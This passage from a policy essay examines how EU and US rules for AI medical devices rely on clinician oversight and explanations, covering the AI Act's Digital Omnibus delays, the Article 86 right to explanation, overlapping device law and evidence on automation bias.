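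- intervene or stop the system.

Unlike the US exemption, this also covers the clinician's power to override the system. But awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since planted errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. The AI Act also requires makers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but amendments in 2026 made clear that no particular level is required, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

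The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14, which will now apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. Makers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before that date without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. A hospital could therefore buy an older diagnostic tool in 2029 whose maker has never had to comply with Article 14, though makers who update their models often may soon lose this exemption.

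### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The right does not cover most AI medical devices. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, whereas medical devices usually count as high-risk through the product-safety laws in Annex I. A patient whose doctor used an AI tool to read her mammogram would not ordinarily have this right. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III. That annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient whom such a system wrongly ranked as low priority might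 have the right.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that are high-risk under that annex, so it will probably have little effect before then. It also wouldn't help a clinician catch a mistake in time, because the patient asks for the explanation after the decision.

### Two laws for one device

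AI medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and existing device law. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving all the product laws to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly. The final text moved only the machinery law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the question as settled for medical devices.

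Manufacturers object that EU device law already regulates their products comprehensively. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, wanted the AI requirements built into device law so that there would be a single route to compliance (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Overlapping laws can create duplicate paperwork and conflicting interpretations, which might delay useful tools or discourage manufacturers from improving them.

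However, the two laws do not necessarily require two assessments. Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess devices before sale), says in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that a single integrated procedure will cover both laws. It also says that developers would have faced the same requirements under either arrangement, because the EU would otherwise have moved those requirements into device law. If so, the manufacturers' proposal would have saved less work than it seemed to.

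Continuing to apply the AI Act directly to medical devices also has advantages. Its requirements on oversight and automation bias can take effect without the Commission first rewriting them for these devices, as it must for machinery. Hospitals can expect the same basic protections from a diagnostic tool as from other high-risk AI.

The more immediate problem may be a shortage of assessors. Team-NB warns that notified bodies for medical devices may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that legislators have done little in almost two years to make this possible. It doubts that the extra year before the rules apply will be enough. A delay in designation could hold up devices even if their makers have met every legal requirement.

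### Whether access to reasons is enough

In both systems, regulators rely partly on clinicians to use the information they receive. But clinicians who are given a reason may still be unable to use it to find an error. In the trial of deliberately biased AI, heat maps designed to make the fault obvious did not significantly reduce the harm the AI caused.

The US exemption depends most heavily on this assumption because it removes other checks. Makers of software that marks abnormalities on X-rays have to show that clinicians read the images better with it, but makers of exempt software don't have to show any such benefit, because the clinician is supposed to be able to judge each recommendation. Software with explanations may therefore reach patients with less testing than software without them, even if the explanations make its mistakes more convincing.

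The assumption is reasonable for much of the software the FDA has in mind. Suppose a program recommends a treatment because a guideline advises it for patients with severe kidney disease. A doctor can read the guideline and check that her patient has the disease. The program applied that rule, so the explanation is faithful, and checking it may take her less work than searching for a treatment herself. The assumption is less reasonable for a language model that proposes a diagnosis from symptoms, because its rationale may be unfaithful and hard to check.

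Regulators can also defend disclosure without assuming that clinicians read it. A hospital can use the documents to avoid buying a tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own. Its safety team can compare the vendor's accuracy figures with local results, and after an injury, investigators can use the documents to find out what went wrong. Like developers who audit a model, these readers can examine many cases.

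Records can show the public how often human review changes an AI's decision. One example, though it does not involve diagnosis, is Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain records about the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 ÷ 38). These figures do not show whether the AI or the reviewers were right in each case.

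The FDA could test whether seeing the reasons for a recommendation helps clinicians catch errors, and it would not need new legislation to do so. It already suggests that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. It could advise them to include both correct and wrong recommendations in these tests and to report how often clinicians override each kind with and without the reasons.
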